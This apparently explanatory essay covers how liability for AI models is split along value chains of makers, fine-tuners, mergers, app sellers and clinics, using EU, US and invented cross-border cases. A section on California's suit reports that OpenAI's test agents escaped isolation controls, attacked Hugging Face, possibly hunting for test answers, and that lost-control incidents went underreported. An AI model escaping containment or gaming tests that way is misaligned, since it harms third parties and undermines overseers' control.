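# Splitting responsibility for an AI model among its makers, modifiers and users in different countries

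## How one AI model passes through several firms and countries

A large AI model like those behind today's chatbots is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. To answer a question, a computer combines the question's text with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model, while others can do only what the file's holder permits.

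Many AI products are built on a model that another firm trained. One firm produces a general model, a second trains it further for a particular kind of work, a third builds it into a product, and a hospital or a bank then uses the product. These firms and users make up the model's value chain, and they are often in different countries. When the product harms someone, which of them should be held legally responsible depends partly on who held the model's weights at each stage and who could still have changed the model or taken it out of use.

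### Pretraining and release

The work starts with pretraining. For language models, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, the developer hides random words in a large body of text and trains the model to fill the gaps, using the hidden words as the right answers. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which is also useful for a wide range of tasks it wasn't trained to perform. The result is a base model, and the firm that pretrains it and releases it or sells access to it is the base model maker. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) put the computation required at between 10^13 and 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight. Few firms can afford to pay for that much computation, so many others build on existing base models.

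When pretraining ends, only the base model maker holds the weights. It can keep them to itself and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the maker's servers and receive the model's answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply their most capable models this way, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. The maker can still retrain the model, add a filter, cut off one customer or shut the model down for everybody. The customer controls only the software around the model.

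The maker can instead publish the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight. Each downloader then has a complete copy on its own machines. The maker can release a better version and urge people to switch, but it cannot alter or recall copies already downloaded. In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that a firm can also download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The report is a political document that argues against Chinese models, but this point applies to models from any country.

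In a middle arrangement, a hosting company downloads an open-weight model and sells API access to it. The host can end its service whenever it likes, but this doesn't affect anyone who has their own copy of the model.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A firm might fine-tune a general model on medical questions and answers, or on its own customer-service records. Wang and colleagues point out that the fine-tuner can do this without knowing how the base model's makers built it, and that those makers need not know that the fine-tuning will happen or what it is for.

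Control over a fine-tuned model can depend on how the fine-tuner got access to the base model. A fine-tuner that starts from downloaded weights produces its own new file. It can change that file again or withdraw the product that runs on it, and the base model's maker can do neither. If the maker instead offers fine-tuning as a service through its API, the customised weights stay on the maker's servers, and the maker can switch them off.

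### Merging

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into one, usually with little or no new training. The simplest method is averaging. Take two imaginary models with three weights each, where real ones have billions:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Equal merge | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Merge with three parts A to one part B | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.4 |

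In general, each merged weight equals λ × (the weight in A) + (1 − λ) × (the weight in B), where λ is A's share and lies between 0 and 1. The equal merge has λ = 0.5 and the last row has λ = 0.75. The method works only if the two models share an architecture, so that every weight in A has a counterpart in B. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually meet this condition.

Klagges and colleagues at the German firm TNG Technology Consulting merged two models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek in varying proportions. Each has 671 billion weights. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, while V3-0324 answers directly. Every mixture they tested gave a working model, and reasoning ability rose fairly smoothly with R1's share. By contrast, models with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually marked off a stretch of reasoning in their answers, and models with a smaller share generally did not. The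 test covered only one pair of closely related models, so the exact figure means little elsewhere. Still, it suggests that people who merge models cannot predict the result's behaviour from the proportions and have to test for it.

Merging models requires no training data. The person doing it performs arithmetic on the weight files one block at a time, so people who could never pretrain a model can still merge them. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes an automated version, in which a search program ran 1,000 trials to find the best way to combine a Japanese-language model with two mathematics models. All three were fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, a base model from the French firm Mistral, so the merged model was already the third step in its chain before anyone had built a product on it.

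Whoever makes the merge holds the new weights but, like the maker of the base model, cannot recall them after publishing them. Fine-tuning and merging can also weaken the safeguards that an earlier developer trained into a model.

### Chains on the public record

Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its engineers compared candidate base models on internal tests, chose Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI, and trained it further. They first trained it at length on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Both stages are fine-tuning in the broad sense, but their scale was unusual. A Cursor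 vice-president said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2.5 followed in May, built from the same Kimi weights, and handyai's *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's own share of the computing for that model as 85 percent.

Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. Dataconomy reported that the company confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed it, and that a co-founder called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said on X that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company, which adds another firm to the chain. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Anysphere told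 the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, with no decision or timetable so far.

The German firm TNG Technology Consulting merges models from China's DeepSeek and publishes the results. It published its first DeepSeek merge in April 2025, and by late May the model was processing close to 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day through a hosting service called Chutes. In July, TNG released a successor, R1T2, merged from three DeepSeek models. In *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025), TNG thanks DeepSeek for "giving their models to the world" and offers the new weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them.

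In the description accompanying the model, users in the EU are asked either to assess their own compliance with the EU's AI Act or to stop using the model after 1 August 2025. The same text appears on *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, a page on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, where an account other than TNG's has uploaded its own copy of the model. When BazaarLink, which resells access to hosted models, retired R1T2 on 12 May 2026, its customers lost the service, but people who had the model file could keep running it.

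In other chains, the firm using a model has no commercial agreement with its developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese firm Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Yet Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told the House investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Apart from the public licence, then, Airbnb has no agreement with Alibaba that could settle who pays for a mistake. Even a firm with full legal control of its product may be slow to remove a model from it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, though it could drop most of the others almost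 at once.

### Duties before harm and compensation after it

The law can require the members of such a chain to take certain steps before anyone is harmed, and have a public authority check that they did. It can also make one of them compensate a person who is injured. A regulator's fine goes to the state and does not compensate the injured patient or customer. A firm may owe compensation even if it met every duty towards its regulator, and may owe none after neglecting a duty if the neglect injured nobody.

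The EU's 2024 AI Act belongs to the first kind and gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital with a diagnostic tool. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) shows how their duties differ. The provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task and go into many products, must document how it built and tested the model and pass information to firms that build on it. A deployer of a high-risk system must arrange human oversight, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months.

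Under the EU AI Act, one chain can contain several providers, since the firm that releases a model and the firm that builds it into a branded product both count as providers. A firm that modifies another firm's model may also become a provider, depending, under EU guidance, on how much computing it used to do so. Other sources use different terms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for a firm in the middle of the chain that adapts a model, and "user" for the organisation that the Act calls the deployer.

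Compensation usually follows one of two rules. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough formula, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a €2,000 test would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a €1 million injury. The expected loss is €10,000, so a careful firm runs the test. Under strict liability, the injured person has to show instead that the product was defective, meaning roughly that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. Evidence that the manufacturer worked carefully generally does not defeat the claim. This matters a good deal to someone who cannot find out how carefully a distant firm trained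 its model.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea that, among several possible payers, a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose the firm selling a product could have caught the error above with the €2,000 test, while the base model maker could have avoided it only by spending €500,000 on retraining. The seller has good reason to run the test if it bears the loss, whereas the maker would sensibly accept an expected loss of €10,000 rather than retrain the model.

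In an AI value chain, it is hard to work out who that party is. Reed and colleagues describe this problem for regulation, but their description also applies to compensation. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how people will use it. The firms that adapt the model work closest to where harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation using the product understands its own use best, but may never hear of flaws discovered earlier in the chain. Some risks come only from the way the parts interact, so the cheapest precaution might require two firms to share what they know. Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, with the organisation using the product still answering first.

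### A case in five countries

The rules can be compared by applying them to one invented case. A firm in China pretrains a base model and publishes the weights. A company in the United States downloads them, fine-tunes the model on medical text and publishes the result. A person in Japan, working alone and unpaid, merges the American version with another model of the same architecture and uploads the merge under a new name. A German firm downloads the merged model, builds it into an app that gives advice on medication, and sells the app under its own brand. A clinic in France uses the app for a patient with weak kidneys, who needs a reduced dose of a drug. The app recommends the ordinary dose, the clinic follows the advice, and the drug injures the patient.

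| Party | Weights it holds | What it can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Base model maker, China | The base model | Its own download page and later versions, but no copy that others hold |
| Fine-tuner, United States | The base model and its fine-tuned version | Its own download page and later versions, but no copy that others hold |
| Person who merges, Japan | The two parent models and the merge | The upload, but no copy that others hold |
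| App seller, Germany | The merged model, on its own servers | The model inside the app, the checks around it, and the app itself |
| Clinic, France | None | Whether and how its staff use the app |

The German firm has paid none of the three earlier parties and has no agreement with them beyond the public licences. The clinic has a contract only with the German firm. At the time of the injury, nobody knows whether the wrong dose was caused by the Chinese firm's pretraining, the American fine-tuning, the other model in the Japanese merge, the merging itself, or the way the German firm built the app.

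## The view that the base model maker should answer

One view is that the firm that pretrained the base model should pay for the French patient's injury. Some people who hold this view want a regulator to impose safety duties on the firm, and others want injured people to be able to claim compensation from it.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, sets out much of the case in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank. In most cases, Zenner writes, "AI developers are best placed to manage the overall risk." They chose the training data and the safeguards, and they hold the logs and records that an injured person would need to show what went wrong. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, makes the same point about evidence ("Victims can't prove what they can't see") in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026),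 an outline of a bill it wants legislatures to adopt.

Both also object to the contracts that makers offer. A startup that wants to adapt a model may have to agree to pay if its version causes harm, even though it did not train the original model and may be unable to fix it. Such terms settle only how the firms share a loss, and they do not bind the French patient, who never agreed to them.

Another argument is that a large maker can often pay damages that would ruin a small app company. But some app companies have rich owners too. Cursor, which built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, now belongs to SpaceX.

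Finally, a flaw in a base model can pass into every product that other firms build on it. The app seller in the earlier example could catch a dosing error with a €2,000 test, while the maker would have to spend €500,000 on retraining. With one product on the market, the test is much cheaper. But if 300 firms had built on the same flawed model and each had to run its own test, they would spend €600,000 in total, and retraining would be cheaper. The two options cost the same at 250 products (500,000 ÷ 2,000). This assumes that the flaw survives fine-tuning and merging, and that one round of retraining fixes every product, although it would not fix weights that people have already downloaded.

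Few people who hold this view would free everyone else from responsibility. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that frontier labs, the firms building the most capable models, are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility. Lior adds that firms hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

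### The European directive and the call to revive it

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to deal with the problem of proof. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal, describes its two main tools. The first would have let national courts order a firm to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system that might have caused damage. The second was a "presumption of causality". If the injured person showed that a firm had breached a duty of care, and that the breach could reasonably have influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach did influence it unless the firm proved otherwise.

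These tools would have worked against makers, sellers and professional users. The directive would therefore have made it easier to establish that a base model maker had been careless, but it would not have made the maker the first who had to pay. Parliament had asked for strict liability in 2020, in a resolution that Voss drafted, but for the operators of high-risk systems.

Work on the directive stopped while the EU negotiated the AI Act. In September 2024 a study by Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the text. Voss told Euronews (2025) that this would mean "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech" and leave startups to cope with 27 national legal systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had argued that more liability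 rules could stifle innovation and investment. Lagodinsky replied for the Greens in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025) that the withdrawal would cause the result the Commission wanted to avoid. Parliament was divided, and its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The withdrawal became official that October.

The argument returned in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into outside computer systems. During a debate in Strasbourg on 22 October, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba asked the Commission to bring the directive back. In its own statement, *S&Ds on AI governance*, the Socialists' S&D Group demands safety from anyone who develops or deploys the technology, not only from base model makers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, went further. According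 to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, she wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She drew a comparison with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" and for which they hold the manufacturer liable.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who had helped lead Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that Socialists and Greens were living on a different planet, that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, and that Europe has to lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the withdrawal on national governments. He described "a big reluctance by the Council" and said that the AI Act and the new product liability directive cover some of the same issues (Soares, 2026, *European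 Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that its fines do not go to victims, so the rulebook argument is weak on compensation. Kokalari's worry about competitiveness is harder to dismiss, but it depends on who would pay. American and Chinese firms make most of the models that European companies build on. A rule that moved losses from European app sellers to those firms could help many European businesses, while adding to the costs of a European base model maker such as Mistral. Not everyone on the centre-right agrees with Kokalari. In the same debate Voss, from the same political group, proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

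### Safety duties on model makers

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act set out the main duties of model makers. They apply to a provider anywhere in the world that makes a general-purpose AI model available in the EU, whether by download, through an API or inside a product. As a rough guide, with exceptions, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly what a model with a billion weights needs, and can generate language, images or video. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

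California and New York have set their thresholds higher and also look at the developer's revenue.

| Law | Makers it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Documentation for authorities, information for firms building on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
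| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Testing, including simulated attacks; reduction of systemic risks; incident reports; cybersecurity | As for Article 53 |
| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A report on each new model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers; for the larger firms, a published safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
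| RAISE Act, New York | Developers of the most capable models with annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Some open-weight models are exempt from parts of Article 53, but models with systemic risk are not. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first step, in August 2026, was to ask companies about their safety practices. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute mentioned a press report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

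Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and now wants it to go further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) confirms OpenAI's support for SB 53 and the RAISE Act and asks Congress for mandatory national rules. The company wants these rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". Its proposals cover testing, independent assessment and incident reports, but not compensation for people injured by a model.

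The French patient gains little from any of these laws. California and New York wrote theirs to address catastrophes. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Neither state lets an injured person sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. Article 53 is more relevant to the patient, because it can require the maker to tell firms building on the model what the model cannot do. A seller who ignored such a warning about medical dosing would struggle to show that it had been careful.

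### The base model as a component

Van Sparrentak's phone charger is a finished product, while a base model inside another firm's app is more like the battery cell inside the charger. American product liability law has a separate rule for suppliers of parts and raw materials. The best-known statement of that rule is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that courts often follow but are not bound by.

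Under that rule, a supplier is liable if its component is defective and the defect causes the harm. Even if the component is sound, the supplier is liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. A supplier who only sells a sound part is not liable for a defective product that somebody else makes with it. The *Restatement* says that basic materials such as sand, gravel and kerosene cannot have a defective design; a manufacturer who chooses the wrong material is responsible for that mistake.

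Courts applied this reasoning to Teflon, a plastic made by the chemical company DuPont. In the 1980s a small firm called Vitek used it in jaw implants, which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt and the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996, reasoning that Teflon was safe for many uses and that Vitek had designed the implant.

By the same reasoning, the Chinese firm in the medication case would probably not be liable. It had no part in designing the German app and did not know that it existed. The patient would therefore have to show that the base model was itself defective, which would require some account of what a sound base model does. A general language model that gets kidney doses wrong may be unsuited to giving medical advice rather than defective, as Teflon was unsuited to jaw implants. A model would be easier to call defective if it had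 a flaw that was dangerous in almost any product, such as a tendency to reveal passwords.

The comparison with raw materials such as sand is imperfect because a base model's maker designs it, selecting its data and deciding what it should refuse to do. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), which applies the component rules to AI, proposes weighing factors such as the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which precautions are most efficient, and whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use. These factors would often favor holding the maker responsible for a flaw from pretraining, and the seller responsible for an app without a check on kidney function.

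The rule on taking part in the design also has the awkward side effect of putting more legal risk on a maker that sends engineers to help a hospital supplier fit the model safely than on one that publishes the weights and never asks what people do with them.

The best-known attempt to use the rule against an AI company is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of talking with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. Two former Google engineers had founded the company that made the app, and Google later rehired them and paid to license the company's technology. Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component, the app's underlying language model.

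In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed that claim to proceed. She treated the app as a product, at least for complaints about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and found that Garcia had alleged enough about Google's role in integrating its models into the app. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Google denied designing the app or any component of it.

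The case never reached trial. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the model was defective or how much Google had contributed. The ruling is therefore weak support for suing a base model maker, and even weaker if the maker had no involvement in the app. Character.AI's later bankruptcy filing, which Kahn (2026) mentions in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, does support the point about money, because anyone with a new claim over the app would much rather be able to sue Google as well.

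### Proposals for strict liability

Under several proposals, the injured person would not even have to show a defect. Kahn compares this strict liability to the rule that someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it hurts anybody, however good the cage was. American law already has a category for ultrahazardous activities, of which blasting with explosives is the classic example. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because no precaution fully removes the risk it poses to digital infrastructure.

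Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled practices to measure a company against. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

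The Future of Life Institute therefore proposes a statute covering developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would apply only to catastrophes that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several such developers contributed, each would owe the victims the full amount (joint and several liability), and they would then divide the damages according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Startups, firms that deploy models and ordinary users would owe nothing, and a contract making any of them cover the developer's losses would be void.

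OpenAI has taken more than one position on this question. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people or for causing over $1 billion in property damage. The Future of Life Institute wants developers to pay automatically for nearly the same catastrophes. Anthropic backed a rival bill. Later in the year, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc, citing Politico, describes it as similar to van Sparrentak's idea. It is narrower in one respect, because it would cover companies based on their models' hacking ability and so might not cover a maker whose model gives bad medical advice.

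*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties calling for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. Liability also appeals to people who dislike regulation. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, prefers product liability to government approval of models. He would use lawsuits instead of the official checks that many European supporters of liability want to keep.

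### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days in July. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of experimental models, and it acknowledged in August that the models had got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

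The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. It says the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any resulting profits. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) also describes the suit as an attempt to change the company's business practices. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for damages.

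This is one of the simplest cases of responsibility for AI, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and designed the test, and no other firm had yet bought or changed anything. The suit therefore cannot settle how to divide a loss along a value chain. It may still influence such cases, because it puts the adequacy of an AI provider's safeguards before a court, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes. A ruling on how closely a careful maker monitors its models could become a benchmark in later negligence claims.

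The attack also helps explain why van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the product liability directive applies to products already on the market.

### What makers can foresee, and whether they would close their models

The main objection to holding the base model maker responsible is that it cannot foresee everything others will do with a general model. The Chinese firm did not know that someone in Japan would merge a descendant of its model with another model, or that a German company would sell the result as medical advice.

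Part of this objection fails on ordinary legal principles. Blycha and colleagues explain that in negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if its general kind was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. They are writing about firms that deploy AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to makers. Any firm that releases a capable language model knows that people will ask it about medicines and that it will sometimes be wrong.

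The maker's lack of control is a better argument. The maker could not test the Japanese merge before it existed, and cannot fix or recall it now. How much it could have done beforehand depends partly on whether safeguards survive fine-tuning and merging. Even the Future of Life Institute partly accepts this argument. Under its bill, a developer that publishes its weights would answer for other people's versions only if the catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable, and only for five years after release.

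Critics also fear that makers would respond to liability by withholding their weights. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their own customers' markets. Both reactions would be sensible, since a maker that sells access through an API keeps control of the model and can charge more for risky work, and a company that has to pay for mistakes in its customers' medical apps may prefer to build the apps itself.

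The Teflon litigation suggests that the fear is reasonable. DuPont won, but it spent tens of millions of dollars on lawyers. Before the cases ended, it stopped selling its materials for permanent implants, and other suppliers also pulled back. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to protect suppliers from most such suits, because it feared that patients would no longer be able to get implants. Implants were a tiny part of DuPont's sales, so leaving that market cost it almost nothing. But selling access to models is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would be more likely to raise prices than to leave.

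Firms that give weights away are in a position closer to DuPont's. Alibaba earns nothing from Airbnb's use of Qwen, so even a small chance of paying for Airbnb's mistakes would be a reason to stop publishing, unless Alibaba gains enough from open release in other ways. Zenner argues in the CEPA essay that clear liability rules would turn uncertain liability into a risk that companies can price. A maker that charges for its model can pass the cost of that risk on to its customers, but one that gives its weights away would have to bear it alone.

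## The view that whoever changes the model should take over responsibility

A second view holds that whoever changes a model is responsible for the changed version, or at least for the effects of the change. This puts less pressure on firms that publish their weights, because responsibility goes to whoever has control. In the medication case, the American firm and the person in Japan would be responsible ahead of the Chinese firm.

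The people who change a model usually know more about the change than anyone else. They choose the data, have a purpose in mind and can test the result before they release it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, imagine an organisation that takes one of the most capable models and fine-tunes it on hate speech from the message board 4chan. The original maker has no part in the change and may never hear of it. If the AI Act's safety duties did not pass to the organisation, nobody would have to assess the more dangerous model that results.

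Older product law works in a similar way. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) traces the Act's rules on modification to the European Commission's "Blue Guide", a handbook on product rules. Under the handbook, important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product. A workshop that buys a machine, rebuilds it for another job and sells it may have to take on a manufacturer's duties, because the original safety checks covered a different machine.

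This reasoning is weaker for flaws that were in the model before anyone changed it. Hacker and Holweg themselves defend duties on base model makers, who can deal with such flaws at the source. A takeover rule therefore needs to limit which responsibilities pass to the modifier. EU law has three takeover rules, each with a different limit.

| Rule | How somebody takes over | What they take over |
|---|---|---|
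| AI Act, Article 25(1) | By rebranding or substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by turning another system to a high-risk purpose | All the provider's duties for that system |
| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | By changing a model significantly, usually with more than a third of the original training compute | Duties for the modification only, or full safety duties if the model has systemic risk |
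| Product liability directive, Article 8(2) | By substantially modifying a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplying it | Strict liability, unless the defect is in a part that the change did not affect |

### Taking over a high-risk system

Article 25(1) applies to AI systems, meaning a model plus the other parts people need to use it, such as an interface. A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its purpose, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit. It is also high-risk if it is part of a product whose safety an outside body has to check, as with many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

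Rebranding is the easiest transfer of responsibility to recognise. A firm that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, although it and the original provider can agree by contract to divide the duties differently. Hacker and Holweg justify this on the grounds that a brand leads people to trust a system. They would extend the rule to general-purpose models, so that a company offering its staff a renamed GPT-4 as "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider. The rule would not apply to the name "UnicornGPT", which does not suggest that the company helped to develop the model. The Act contains no such rule for models, and the proposed one would do little for safety because a firm could avoid it by choosing a different name.

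A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that was not foreseen or planned for in the original conformity assessment. It must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department adds performance reviews and attendance records so that it can also use the software to assess existing staff for promotion. It also adds a feature for judging applicants from video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. It is much less clear whether the modification is substantial if the retailer only retrains the software on the latest year's applications, or uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring and lower the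 cut-off for the shortlist.

Whether customers who change a model become its providers depends largely on how many kinds of later change the vendor planned for in its original assessment. Customers can make the changes it planned for without taking over responsibility, so they take over much sooner if it planned for few.

A company can change a system's purpose without changing its software. If it builds a tool that sends CVs to a general chatbot and returns a ranked shortlist, it becomes the provider, because it is using a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg think a personnel department would also become a provider if it ran a few candidates through ChatGPT, even if people checked the results by hand. Schnurr is less sure about staff who only ask a general assistant to summarise CVs, and warns that a low threshold would turn a great many users into providers.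 AI agents are a harder case still, because an agent might begin to assess candidates during a wider task without anyone having decided to use it for that.

When a modifier takes over responsibility, the original firm is no longer the provider of that particular system. Article 25(2) still obliges it to give the new provider the information, technical access and help needed for compliance, unless it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The modifier, though, seems to have no direct duty to tell the original provider about the change. The original provider, which understands the system best, may therefore not hear about a modification in time to warn against it.

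The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The EU has moved the deadline for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, puts the Act's full effect in 2028. Even then, Article 25(1) will not apply to the American fine-tuner or the person in Japan, because each changed a model rather than a high-risk system. The German firm is a provider regardless of Article 25(1), because it sells its own app under its own name.

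### One third of the original computing

The Act does not specify when somebody who changes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), someone other than the original provider who changes the model (a "downstream modifier") becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a difference is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

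For ordinary language models, the Commission accepts this estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

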